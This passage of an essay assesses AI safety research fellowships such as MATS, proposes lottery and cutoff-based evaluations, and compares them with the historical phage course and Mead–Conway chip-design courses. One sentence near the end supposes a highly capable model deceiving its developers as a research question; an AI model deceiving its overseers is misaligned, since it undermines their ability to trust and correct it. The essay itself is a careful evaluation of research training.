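MATS asked alumni how it had influenced their publications. Seventy-eight per cent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. MATS did not report these two answers separately, though together they could mean anything from a slim chance to near certainty. Ten per cent said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, 14 per cent said by one to six months, and 8 per cent thought it had made the work much better. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which does not need a reviewer's approval.

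Thirty per cent of surveyed alumni said they would have come to MATS without the stipend, which was then $4,800 a month. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant finding in the survey, because people that motivated would probably have found their way into alignment research anyway. The finding can also support the opposite conclusion, since someone willing to give up that much money for a place presumably expects to gain a lot from it, and perhaps doesn't expect to find a similar mentor elsewhere.

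The most impressive claims are about new organisations. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. A founder of Timaeus, another research organisation, thought that something like its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. If these judgements are right, a few founders could account for much of the programme's effect, because they create jobs for other people. Some respondents had regrets. One thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their previous job, and another found the experience slightly negative overall.

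### Skill or a better résumé?

In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered another survey, which asked how MATS had helped them:

| What alumni credited | Number of respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The analyst who summarised these answers for MATS wrote that connections and a stronger résumé dominate the list and that alumni named skills less often. But skills come first in the table. The summary is defensible only if résumé, connections and references count as one category, which has 75 mentions against 32 for skills. There are 126 answers in total, so some people must have given more than one, and the 75 mentions may come from far fewer than 75 people. In the 2024 survey, too, alumni explaining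 how MATS had helped them get through job applications credited skills (49 per cent) more often than credentials that employers recognise (38 per cent).

The order matters because a fellow who becomes more skilled adds to what the field can do, while a credential mainly affects who gets the job. Credentials still have some value, and Thomas-Walters agrees that programmes may save employers a lot of searching even if every fellow would have entered the field anyway.

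MATS (2026) warns that the 2025 survey attracted its more engaged and successful alumni, and recommends treating the results as an upper bound. Its employment figures need even more caution. Among the 18 respondents from one recent group, 94 per cent supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models. Both figures can be right only if nearly all of them belong in both categories. The accompanying text gives the share at safety organisations as 50 to 80 per cent or more, but no group in the table is below 83 per cent. These figures can't be relied on as placement rates until MATS explains what it counted.

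The publication records are better evidence than the surveys because they do not depend on who responds. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a list of alumni papers, which includes at least one paper by 31 of the 33 fellows in group 6.1 but only 12 of the 87 in group 9.0. The earlier group had had about two years to publish and the later one about six months, so the difference does not show that the fellows got worse.

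The same records contain a smaller version of the selection problem. The groups whose numbers end in .1 appear to consist of fellows who stayed for the funded extension. Across rounds 5 to 8, 134 of the 179 fellows in those groups (75 per cent) had published, compared with 69 of the other 116 (59 per cent). The extra months may have allowed them to finish their papers, or the fellows whose projects were going well may have been the ones who applied for an extension and got it.

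### Better evidence from biology

Universities have taught research courses in biology on a much larger scale, and some have compared their students with other students. In SEA-PHAGES, students collect samples from their surroundings and spend the first term isolating a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, and purifying its DNA. They spend the second term identifying the genes in its genome. *Publishing student-led discoveries in genetics* reports that more than 35,000 students at over 150 colleges and universities have taken part since 2008. Bacteriophages are so diverse that a beginner has a good chance of finding one that nobody has described.

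*An inclusive Research Education Community (iREC)* (Hanauer, Graham and colleagues, 2017) compared SEA-PHAGES students with students in ordinary laboratory courses, using surveys of 2,850 people at 67 institutions. Students had not been assigned at random, so the researchers used propensity score matching. This method uses background information, such as grades and family income, to estimate how likely each student was to take the research course. It then compares students who took the course with students who were about as likely to take it but didn't.

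SEA-PHAGES students scored higher than comparison students on five of six measures that tend to go with staying in science, including whether they felt the project was theirs and whether they thought of themselves as scientists. They were no more confident in their ability to do scientific work. They also took more science courses in each of the next three terms, which is more convincing evidence than survey answers. To check whether keener students had simply chosen the research course, the researchers looked only at students who were already set on science, and found similar differences.

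Hanauer and colleagues say they do not know how the course affects careers. They report that by 2017 students had isolated about 10,000 bacteriophages and sequenced about 1,400, and that the programme had produced more than 70 reviewed publications, 40 of them short genome announcements. These numbers show that beginners can collect useful data when thousands of them follow the same procedure. Without a comparison group, however, they do not show that the course made anyone better at discovering things.

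The Freshman Research Initiative at the University of Texas at Austin offers new students up to three consecutive research courses, each in a faculty-led laboratory, with projects ranging from diagnostic tests for the Zika virus to programming robots. In *Early Engagement in Course-based Research Increases Graduation Rates*, Rodenbusch, Hernandez and colleagues matched 2,449 participants with the same number of other students. Matching was essential because, before it, 96 per cent of participants but only 22 per cent of the other students had entered through the College of Natural Sciences. After matching, the two groups had almost identical backgrounds and test scores.

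According to eCampus News, the programme raised the chance of graduating from 66 to 83 per cent, and the chance that a graduate's degree was in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) from 71 to 94 per cent. UT Austin's *Hands-On Science Courses Boost Graduation Rates and STEM Retention* (2016) presents this as two extra graduates and three extra STEM degrees for every ten participants. But these percentages match the statistical model's estimates only for students who completed all three courses.

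The model works with odds, the number of students who graduate for each one who does not. For the matched students the odds of graduating within six years were 1.96, or 66 per cent. Completing all three courses multiplied the odds by 2.43, which gives 4.76, or 83 per cent. The same calculation for the other students gives these rates:

| Courses completed | Odds ratio, graduating within six years | Implied rate | Odds ratio, STEM degree | Implied rate |
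|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (matched students) | 1 | 66% | 1 | 71% |
| First only | 0.63 | 55% | 0.69 | 63% |
| First and second | 1.07 | 68% | 1.37 | 77% |
| All three | 2.43 | 83% | 6.08 | 94% |

The estimates for one or two courses are too uncertain to show an effect in either direction. The estimates for all three courses are clearly positive, with confidence intervals of 1.34 to 4.43 for graduation and 3.65 to 10.12 for a STEM degree.

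A student who drops out of university in the second term cannot finish the third course, while the matched group includes people who dropped out early. A programme with no effect would therefore still appear to help those who finished it and harm those who left after one course. The table shows roughly this pattern, so it isn't good evidence that students need three terms of research to benefit. A fairer test would compare everyone who started the first course with their matched counterparts, whether or not they continued. The Texas programme may well work, but two extra graduates for every ten people who join is probably too optimistic.

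Matching also cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded. The National Academies' *Undergraduate Research Experiences for STEM Students* (2017) points out that the groups in Texas, as in most such studies, may have differed in motivation. It describes one of the few exceptions, a 1998 study by Nagda and colleagues, who chose participants for a research programme at random from the applicants. Participants were less likely than the control group to drop out of their subject. The effect was strongest for African American students, the only ethnic group for which it was statistically significant. White participants left at half the rate of white students in the control group, but that difference could have been due to chance.

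The National Academies also describes a finding that may apply more directly to AI safety. Students who already wanted a biomedical career did not become keener after joining a research programme, but they were less likely than similar students to lose interest. Most applicants to AI safety fellowships are already keen, so a programme could still have a large effect by keeping them in the field through a year or two when a grant runs out or an application fails.

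The biology studies mostly measured whether undergraduates stayed in science and graduated. They are useful evidence for a university deciding whether to offer beginners a research course, but much weaker evidence about MATS, where 60 per cent of the alumni in the 2024 survey already had a master's degree or a doctorate, and the hope is that fellows will do research that other people need.

### A lottery for the last places

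Random selection would, on average, even out motivation and every other unrecorded difference between the people admitted and those turned away. In summer 2026 MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 or so applicants on a waiting list. Suppose that mentors had chosen the first 60 fellows as usual, and that MATS had drawn the other 60 by lot from the remaining 123 people, all of whom a mentor was willing to supervise. Eighteen months later, researchers could compare how many of the 60 people drawn and the 63 not drawn were working full time on AI safety. They would have to count people who declined their offers as part of the drawn group, because those who accept may be more committed.

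The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. If a share *p*₁ would be in the field without an offer and *p*₂ with one, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. The 7.85 comes from the usual requirements of a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Nobody knows *p*₁ for people who narrowly miss a place at MATS, so the examples here assume 50 per cent:

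| In the field without an offer | In the field with an offer | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 36 |
| 50% | 70% | 91 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |

One round with about 60 people in each group could detect a difference of 24 percentage points. Three such rounds, a year's worth on MATS's new schedule, could detect a difference of about 15 points, and detecting a ten-point difference would take seven rounds. An effect of 15 points is plausible for a programme of this kind. When Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen (2026) randomly offered mentoring and help with application costs to high-achieving African candidates for graduate school, the share who enrolled in Europe or North America nearly doubled from 16 per cent.

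People who lose the lottery can apply again, which makes the effect harder to detect. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26 per cent of applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. If 30 per cent of the losers got in later and benefited as much as the winners, a true difference of 20 points would shrink to 14, and the study would need about 183 people in each group instead of 91. Others would join a different fellowship. The study would then compare a place at MATS now with whatever else these people could find, which is still what a funder would want to know before paying for another place.

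Kidd's main objection to random selection is that AI is advancing so fast that every round counts, and slightly weaker fellows could waste the best mentors' time. MATS's own research suggests that the loss would be small. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application data explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, depending on the round, and describes fine distinctions within the top fifth of applicants as largely guesswork. Mentors rated only the people who got in, so these figures are weak evidence about the applicants MATS rejected outright, but a lottery would leave those applicants out. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues similarly found that in American programmes combining a medical degree with a doctorate, no measure in the applications predicted students' later performance, even when they compared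 the top fifth with the bottom fifth.

Other selective programmes have used lotteries. J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation* describes a trial with 2,084 high-school seniors, some of whom were offered places in summer programmes at an elite technical institution. *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* reports that those offered a place were more likely to graduate from an elite college and to earn a STEM degree.

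### Using the applicants already on file

A programme that will not hold a lottery could compare applicants just above its admission line with those just below it. Thomas-Walters recommends this method, called regression discontinuity. Researchers plot a later outcome, such as working in the field, against the application score and look for a jump at the line. Applicants just above and just below the line should be nearly equal in ability, so a jump would be the effect of getting in. The study can use past applicants, provided they consent or the programme has another lawful basis for using their data, and no mentor has to accept anyone they did not choose.

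MATS would need to compare the last person on each mentor's list who got an offer with the first who did not. With about 63 people on the waiting list, one round would provide at most about 60 such pairs. MATS also used a numerical score earlier, to select the 600 or so people who could apply to mentors, but mentors almost never ranked the people who had only just passed that cutoff. Passing it therefore hardly changed anyone's chance of a place, and a study comparing people just above and below it would find no effect even if the fellowship were excellent.

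This method also needs more people than a lottery, often around three times as many, because near the cutoff it is hard to separate the effect of admission from the effect of a slightly higher score. Detecting a 20-point difference could take about 270 people on each side of the cutoff. MATS would need several years of applicants, and a fellowship with 15 places would never have enough, so Thomas-Walters suggests that programmes combine their data. They would have to agree on what counts as success before anyone looked at the results.

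Both designs measure the effect on borderline applicants. The strongest fellows might gain more, because they get the most from a good mentor, or less, because several employers would have hired them anyway. Neither design would show whether a fellow's employer could have hired someone just as good. To find out, researchers would have to ask employers who their second choice was and how much worse they expected that person to be.

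Universities could start sooner, since popular courses already turn applicants away and don't need to match each student with a willing mentor. A course the size of Harvard's could fill its 65 places by lottery from the qualified applicants and follow 65 of those it turned away, which would be enough to detect a difference of about 23 points in a single year. A year later, it could also give both groups the same small research task and have someone grade the results without knowing who took the course. That would measure whether students had become better researchers, which none of the career surveys do.

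## Which courses have helped found a field before, and how close is the parallel?

A lottery could show whether a course makes its students better researchers, but it takes decades to see whether a course has helped found a field, so the only evidence for that is historical. Two courses have a strong claim to have done so. From 1945 to 1970, a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, taught biologists and physicists to experiment on viruses, and people who know it well often credit it with starting molecular biology. In autumn 1978, Lynn Conway taught a course at MIT in which students designed their own computer chips. By the early 1980s, 120 universities around the world offered courses based on the same methods.

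### Viruses that anyone could count

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria, and SEA-PHAGES students now isolate them in their first term. Max Delbrück, who founded the Cold Spring Harbor course, came to phages from theoretical physics. According to *Delbruck*, a 1969 profile in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science*, he became interested in biology in Copenhagen, where Niels Bohr was speculating that ideas from quantum mechanics might apply to living things. Delbrück hoped to find a paradox in biology as strange as light behaving as both a wave and a particle. He never found one, but the search led him to phages, which are very simple and yet reproduce.

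Delbrück went to Caltech in the late 1930s to work on fruit flies, but a chance conversation there turned his attention to phages, according to *Deep Reads*. A fruit fly takes about ten days to produce a new generation. A phage that infects a bacterium produces about 200 new phages in half an hour, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993).

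Phages are also easy to count. A student dilutes a sample, mixes a little of it with bacteria in soft agar, pours the mixture into a dish and leaves it overnight. The bacteria grow into a cloudy layer. Wherever a phage landed, it and its descendants kill the surrounding bacteria and leave a clear spot, called a plaque. *A biosafety level 2 virology lab for biotechnology undergraduates* describes a version that students still do. If 0.1 millilitres of a millionfold dilution gives 150 plaques, each millilitre of the original sample held

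150 × 10 × 1,000,000 = 1.5 billion phages.

The random error on a count of 150 is about √150, or 12, so the standard error from a single dish is about 8 per cent.

Plaque counting works only if each plaque comes from one phage. Félix d'Hérelle, one of the discoverers of phages, had claimed that the method was sound. *From plaques to pocks* describes how Macfarlane Burnet, a Melbourne-trained doctor, confirmed the theory behind it and improved d'Hérelle's sampling. *Bacteriophage titering by optical density means* quotes Gunther Stent, an early phage researcher, who wrote in 1963 that plaque counting had probably done more than any other single factor to make phage research possible.

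At Caltech, Delbrück and Emory Ellis measured how phages multiply by infecting bacteria and counting plaques at intervals. The count stays level at first, because an infected bacterium makes one plaque however many phages are growing inside it, then jumps when the bacteria burst. If it goes from 100 to 20,000, each bacterium has released about 200 phages. Thomas Anderson, who took early electron microscope pictures of phages, later called Delbrück's papers from this time "a little green island of logic in the mud-flat of conflicting reports". The remark appears in the National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993).

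### Seven phages and a summer course

The reports conflicted partly because most laboratories used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves. If two laboratories got different results, nobody could tell whether one had made a mistake or their viruses behaved differently. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated what became known as the phage treaty. Researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, all of which infect strain B of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In practice they did most of their work on T2 and T4.

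A drawback of the treaty was that all seven phages kill the bacteria they infect. Others, such as lambda, can lie dormant inside a bacterium for many generations, which someone who worked only on the treaty phages would never have seen.

The first phage course followed in the summer of 1945. Delbrück was the main instructor for the first three years, and the course ran for 26 years in a row. Milislav Demerec, the laboratory's director, made it possible. He was a fruit-fly geneticist who saw early that bacteria and phages would be better tools, switched to them, and helped others do the same. The course also continued after two older institutions merged to form Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, which still ran postgraduate courses and a phage conference at the time of its 1965 annual report (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1965).

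Applicants to the first course had to pass a mathematics test that covered multiplying and dividing large numbers, some calculus and exponential functions. Students would have needed these skills in the lab to calculate dilutions and follow populations that doubled every half hour or so. Like Harvard's fine-tuning assignment, the test saved teaching time.

The students ranged from new postdoctoral researchers to the eminent nuclear physicist Leo Szilard, who took the course in 1947. Some physicists had become curious about biology through *What Is Life?*, a short book in which Erwin Schrödinger restated some of Delbrück's ideas about genes. Szilard later sent others to the course. In an oral history, the biologist Lark (2015) recalls asking Szilard for work and being advised to spend the summer on the course instead. Lark was eighteen and couldn't afford the fees, so Mark Adams, who had taken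 over the teaching from Delbrück, offered Lark a job washing dishes for the course.

Former students could stay in touch through annual phage meetings. Only eight people came to the first, in Nashville in 1947, although the course had already run twice. The meetings moved to Cold Spring Harbor in 1950 and eventually drew hundreds. When the laboratory there devoted its 1953 symposium to viruses, 272 scientists attended, according to Cobb (2013).

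Delbrück also made sure that people published. He would take colleagues to Caltech's marine laboratory, lock them up with paper and pencils, and tell them to write. They criticised one another's drafts while his wife, Manny, typed, and after three days each had a finished paper.

### An experiment that students could repeat

The best-known phage experiment needs little more than test tubes, dishes and the ability to count. When a phage kills most of the bacteria in a dish, a few survive, and their descendants are resistant. Either contact with the phage made the survivors resistant, or they had already become resistant through chance mutations. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the only way to find resistant bacteria is to add the phage.

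Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who had begun working with Delbrück in 1941, thought of a way round this. He would grow many separate cultures, each from a few bacteria, add phage to all of them, and see how much the number of survivors varied. Delbrück sent back the mathematics two weeks after hearing the idea.

If contact causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving. The counts of resistant bacteria then vary between cultures only through random sampling, so their variance is about equal to their mean. If mutation causes resistance, a culture's count depends on when its mutations happened. A mutation in the last generation leaves one resistant bacterium, but a mutation ten generations earlier leaves 1,024.

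A simplified version of the calculation shows how large the difference is. Suppose one bacterium doubles *g* times to give *N* = 2ᵍ descendants, and each new bacterium has a small probability μ of mutating. Generation *j* contains 2ʲ bacteria, so on average it has μ2ʲ new mutations, each of which leaves 2ᵍ⁻ʲ resistant descendants. Every generation therefore adds μ*N* to the expected count. Over all *g* generations,

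mean = *g*μ*N* and variance ≈ μ*N*²,

so the variance is about *N*/*g* times the mean. After twenty generations that is roughly 50,000, compared with 1 if contact causes resistance. A real experiment would give a much smaller ratio, because most of the theoretical variance comes from very early mutations that almost never happen. It would still be far above 1.

Luria also took repeated samples from a single culture as a control. These should vary little under either explanation, so a large spread would have pointed to a counting problem. The separate cultures varied far more, so Luria and Delbrück concluded in 1943 that the bacteria had mutated before they were exposed to the phage. This was important because bacteria had seemed to lack ordinary genetics, and even to pass on traits they acquired during their lives, according to Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America.

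The Harvard students who fine-tuned 175 copies of a model used similar reasoning when they repeated each condition to see how much the results varied.

### How much credit does the course deserve?

More than 400 people took the phage course. Of the 130 or so who attended in the first ten years, at least 30 (23 per cent) became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. The National Academy of Sciences account concludes only that the course must at least have confirmed their interest. As with most AI safety programmes, nobody followed a comparison group. The figure is also partly circular because, according to the account in Engineering and Science, nobody counted as a phage biologist without having taken the course, so people who already meant to become phage biologists had to attend.

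Bolder claims are common. Blue Skies and Bench Space, for example, says that nearly all lineages of teachers and students in American molecular biology lead back to Delbrück, Luria or their colleague Alfred Hershey. That may be true, but it doesn't mean much, because most scientists learn from several people. After a few generations, nearly everyone in a field can trace a line to any of its early, well-connected members.

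Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, argues more specifically that new methods let scientists answer questions that had been out of reach, and that the courses gave people practice in using them. Participants took the methods home, and published laboratory manuals spread them further. This is the most convincing case for the course, because a technique is easier to learn at a bench than from a paper. Maloy also credits the phage course and its successors with "spinning off" molecular biology, which is harder to show.

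Maloy is also an insider. Johnston, in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*, lists him among the anniversary speakers and says they all helped develop the course. Susman (1995), in *The Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course (1945-1970)*, calls his history "a 50th anniversary remembrance". Such accounts are valuable for learning how the course worked, but people writing for an anniversary rarely argue that the course made little difference.

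Historians tend to credit several groups with founding molecular biology. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* describes a post-war network with several centres, including the phage group and a British unit that studied the structure of biological molecules. James Watson had trained in phage biology, but he and Francis Crick worked out the double helix in Cambridge, where the British unit was based, with the help of X-ray evidence that no phage course could have supplied. Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge*, says the generally accepted starting point is a 1944 paper by Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, who were not members of the phage group.

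Scientists' accounts of how molecular biology began depend on their backgrounds. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, quotes a group of British experts who in 1968 traced the field largely to physics, chemistry and mathematics, and points out that they left out biology. In the same year, a working group headed by John Kendrew, who studied protein structure, acknowledged that many biochemists resented the term "molecular biology" because they felt they had studied much of the subject first.

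Timing also helped. Lederberg (1995) recalls in *Genetic Recombination in Escherichia coli* that microbial genetics was almost unexplored before the Second World War, so a newcomer in 1946 could find an important question quickly. The founders' main early results, including the growth experiments and the 1943 paper, came before the first course, which gave more people the means to follow up those results.

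Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, studied the group from outside, as a network of people, and later tried to extend the approach to other fields. According to the summary of the model in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, a close group succeeds if it has a research programme, and then disperses as its members move on. Most groups fail, so it is risky to learn only from famous courses, since a forgotten course may have had equally good teaching.

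In the early 1950s Delbrück moved on from phages to *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light, hoping it would help explain the senses as phages had helped explain genes. He taught a summer course on it at Cold Spring Harbor, as he had on phages. By 1969 it had what *Engineering and Science* called a small group of researchers, while hundreds were attending the phage meetings. The founder, the place and the form of teaching were the same, so the difference probably arose in large part because researchers could learn more from phages, or learn it faster.

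### Students who designed their own chips

In the mid-1970s, almost nobody outside a semiconductor company could get a chip made. The drawing of a chip had to follow the rules of a particular factory process, such as how wide the wires must be and how far apart. Each new process had its own rule book, often 40 pages long. Conway, who worked at Xerox's research centre PARC in Palo Alto, and Carver Mead of Caltech set out to make chip design simple enough for people who understood computers but not factories (Conway, 2012, *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution*).

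In 1977 Conway replaced the lengths in the rule books with multiples of one unit, λ, which she set to half the largest of a factory's minimum dimensions. Wires on the chip's two lower layers had to be at least 2λ wide, and metal wires at least 3λ. The rules fitted on two pages. Drawing a transistor was also simple, because one formed wherever a wire on one lower layer crossed a wire on the other. When a factory learned to make smaller features, only the value of λ changed, and old drawings still worked. Critics at PARC called the designs toys, but by Conway's account they often took up far less room than conventional ones, even though the rules made some wires and gaps a little larger than a factory needed.

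Conway's MIT course had 32 students. They spent the first half of the term on the methods and began their projects on 24 October 1978, according to *VLSI Timeline*. They had six weeks, until the 6 December deadline, which is slightly longer than the final project at Harvard. Conway sent the 19 designs to PARC over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Her colleagues there combined the designs to share the cost of manufacture, and Hewlett-Packard made the chips. The students had their chips by 18 January.

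One student's chip, for rotating and mirroring images, worked completely. Guy Steele attempted a whole processor for the programming language LISP, which failed because of three wiring errors. Few AI safety projects produce such clear results. Testing a chip shows whether it does what it should, but after training a probe, a student still has to work out what it has detected.

### From one class to a national service

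Conway turned her lecture notes into an instructor's guide several hundred pages long. The textbook she wrote with Mead and others explained the methods, and the guide let people new to chip design teach them. PARC also used videotapes to train university teachers in short summer courses.

The remaining problem was manufacturing, so in 1979 Conway offered to have chips made for students at every university that taught the course that autumn. Mead advised against it, preferring each university to make its own arrangements, and a senior academic told PARC's director that Conway was crazy, but PARC went ahead. The run, called MPC79, included 82 projects by 124 designers at 12 universities. Designers submitted files to a server, which checked them automatically, and PARC sent out the packaged chips 29 days after the deadline. By the following spring there were 171 projects from 15 universities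 and research organisations.

*The MPC Adventures* (1981), Conway's report from the time, says the results of the student projects also helped to find and correct faults in the textbook, the courses and the design methods. The students were testing the field's methods while they learned to use them, much as students who replicate AI safety papers can find out where a method stops working.

Some of the designs became important. Jim Clark of Stanford used MPC79 to make a prototype graphics chip and founded Silicon Graphics to develop it. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman put their new encryption method, RSA, on a chip. Conway also links the research that followed to the computer companies MIPS and Sun.

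In 1981 the service moved to the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California and took the name MOSIS. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it. A researcher usually paid 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of a whole wafer, according to the Good Science Project's *MOSIS*. Production grew from 258 wafers in 1981 to 1,790 in 1985. Some chips always came out faulty, so staff ordered enough copies to give each researcher a 90 per cent chance of a working one. If half of a factory's chips worked, they ordered four copies, which left a one in sixteen chance that all four would fail.

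MOSIS was expensive to run. It received $9 million over twelve months in 1987 and 1988, and about three quarters went on manufacturing. Government money also paid for 98 per cent of its customers. The US Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation stopped funding it in 1998, but it still exists.

Conway's memoir needs the same caution as the phage researchers', because she presents herself as the main architect of the methods and the book. The Good Science Project starts the story with Mead's courses at Caltech and credits him with the idea of putting many designs on one wafer. However, the dates, the number of projects and the chips are well documented, and the course led to results more directly than in the phage case. Clark learned chip design at PARC, made a prototype on the shared run, and started a company based on it.

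It is less clear how long the industry would have taken to simplify chip design without the courses. The number of components on a chip was doubling about every two years, so companies would have needed simpler methods at some point. MOSIS showed that one organisation could design a chip and another could make it. Many chip companies now own no factory, but the courses were only one of several causes.

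### AI safety courses beside the two older ones

Researchers who study neural networks often borrow from biology. Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, has compiled a list of *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), many in the field look to neuroscience, but Naomi Saphra of Harvard prefers evolutionary biology. These analogies concern how to study a network. Nobody appears to have compared the phage course with AI safety courses at length, so the table's comparison of their features does not reflect an established view.

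| Feature | Phage course | Mead–Conway courses | AI safety research courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared object or standard | Seven phages and one strain of bacteria | Two pages of design rules | Several families of small open-weight models, with no agreement on which to use |
| Time to a result | Overnight for a plaque count | 29 to 43 days for a finished chip | Usually hours or days |
| Recruits from other fields | Physicists and biochemists | Computer scientists new to chip-making | Mathematicians; at Northeastern, doctoral students from outside computer science |
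| Common methods | Plaque counts, growth curves, laboratory manuals | Textbook and instructor's guide | Probes, steering and fine-tuning; ARENA's public curriculum |
| Standing network | Annual phage meetings | ARPANET, conferences and a magazine | Online forums, student groups and fellowships |
| Shared facilities | A summer laboratory | MPC79, then MOSIS | Reimbursed or borrowed computing time |

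AI safety courses do well on speed and cost. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* reports that Harvard reimbursed groups up to about $50 for the mini-project and $500 for the final project, and that most spent much less. AI safety courses also attract people from other fields, and Northeastern does this more deliberately than Delbrück did, by putting a specialist on every team.

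The biggest gap is that the field has no equivalent of the phage treaty. For example, Hahami and colleagues and Macar and colleagues got conflicting results on introspection using different models. As with the phage results before 1944, it is hard to tell whether the models or the methods explain the difference. If both groups had also tested the same two or three models, the answer might be obvious. An agreement across the whole field would be difficult, but a teacher could introduce one for a class by asking students to report each project's main result on one common model as well as on the model they chose.

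Such a rule would have the same drawback as the treaty, since some behaviours may not occur in the chosen models. Choosing models from different developers would reduce that risk. The Good Science Project mentions a similar worry, that MOSIS may have pushed chip researchers towards λ-based designs at the expense of others.

Interpretability also lacks a measurement as dependable as the plaque count. A plaque means a phage landed there, and Burnet had checked the reasoning years before the first course. Even an accurate probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) says the interpretability methods best suited to large models often gave results that were easy to misinterpret and sometimes misleading. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, Barak makes measurement one of the two main themes of Harvard's course and says AI researchers have repeatedly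 managed to improve whatever they could measure. He adds that safety is harder to measure, partly because it can depend on how a system behaves in the worst case.

A student who counts plaques correctly adds a reliable number to a shared body of knowledge, even if the experiment is dull, whereas experts may dispute what the result from a correctly trained probe means. Finding a trustworthy measurement would therefore probably help AI safety courses more than any change in how they teach.

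### Companies, changing models and stand-ins

In the early 1940s, Delbrück and Luria studied phages almost alone and had no well-funded competitors, while most other scientists were busy with the war. A student who studies language models today works on a small version of what companies study with far more money, staff and computing power.

Conway's position was closer to that student's. Semiconductor companies had the factories and most of the knowledge, and her critics asked what a tiny group could offer a huge industry. She responded by working on how to make chip design easy for outsiders, a problem the companies were neglecting. She also needed the companies' help, since Xerox paid her team and Hewlett-Packard made the chips. Some in the industry later complained that MOSIS was giving free services to their future competitors.

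The MIT students' chips were cruder than Intel's, but they came from a real factory. AI safety students can't order a small share of a frontier model. The closest equivalent to MOSIS would be a company that collected experiments from many universities, ran them on its own closed models and sent back the measurements. The company would have to protect its secrets. MOSIS did something similar by keeping designs confidential from manufacturers and manufacturers' processes from researchers.

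The models people study also change much faster than the phages did. Someone who worked on T4 in 1965 could build directly on a result from 1945. A downloaded model's weights stay the same, but people lose interest in it once better models appear, and a result about an old model may be of little use for understanding the new ones.

Chip designers faced the same problem, since factories kept shrinking the features on chips. The λ rules solved it by giving dimensions as multiples of λ instead of fixed lengths. A lower-layer wire was 6 micrometres wide in 1978 and 5 in 1979, but it was 2λ wide in both years. AI safety would benefit from more results that stay true as models grow. OATML's finding about corrupt documents is a good example, because it held for models of very different sizes.

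The last and most serious difference is in whether the stand-in has the property being studied. Phages stood in for more complex organisms, and some biologists thought them too simple to be informative. But Delbrück wanted to know what a gene is, and phages have genes. A student who wants to know how a highly capable model might deceive its developers may be working with a model that isn't capable enough to do so.

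The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022) that larger systems can behave in ways that smaller ones do not. In a companion essay, he added that careful findings still often generalise surprisingly far. He gave the phage group as a prime example, since its members studied viruses and bacteria and learned things that were also true of humans. Steinhardt partly accepts the objection that all living things share an ancestry, but replies that nobody could be sure beforehand that this would be enough. Gene regulation, for instance, works somewhat differently in bacteria and in people.

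A reader of the essay raised a better objection, that phage researchers already knew a good deal about the humans and other complex organisms they hoped to explain, so they could tell which results were likely to apply. Aliens who had seen only *E. coli* might conclude that intelligent life on Earth reproduces by splitting in two.

AI safety students are somewhere between the phage researchers and the aliens. Large and small language models have something like a common ancestry, because developers build most of them on the same basic design and train them on overlapping text. Students can also test how the larger models behave. But for now, only the companies that own the closed models can examine their internals to check whether a mechanism students found in a small model is there too.

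## What research fits a student's computing budget?

Even when a large model's weights are public, a student who wants to examine it needs compute, which is mostly time on GPUs, the chips that run language models. Harvard's groups could claim up to about $50 for the mini-project and $500 for the final project, far less than fellows get. MATS gave each fellow $12,000 for the 12 weeks of summer 2026, raised this to $8,000 a month in the autumn, and offers up to $16,000 a month on its technical tracks for winter 2027. Anthropic's fellows receive roughly $60,000 in compute over four months, according to Granted AI, a website about grants.

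These sums are easier to compare as hours on an H100, a GPU that researchers use widely. In mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, the budgets buy the following:

| Budget | H100 hours | Equivalent running day and night |
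|---|---|---|
| Harvard mini-project, $50 per group | 18 | One GPU for 18 hours |
| Harvard final project, $500 per group | 182 | One GPU for about a week |
| MATS, summer 2026, $12,000 per fellow | 4,380 | Two GPUs for 12 weeks |
| MATS, autumn 2026, $8,000 a month | 2,920 a month | Four GPUs |
| MATS, winter 2027, up to $16,000 a month | 5,840 a month | Eight GPUs |
| Anthropic Fellows, about $60,000 | 21,900 | Seven or eight GPUs for four months |

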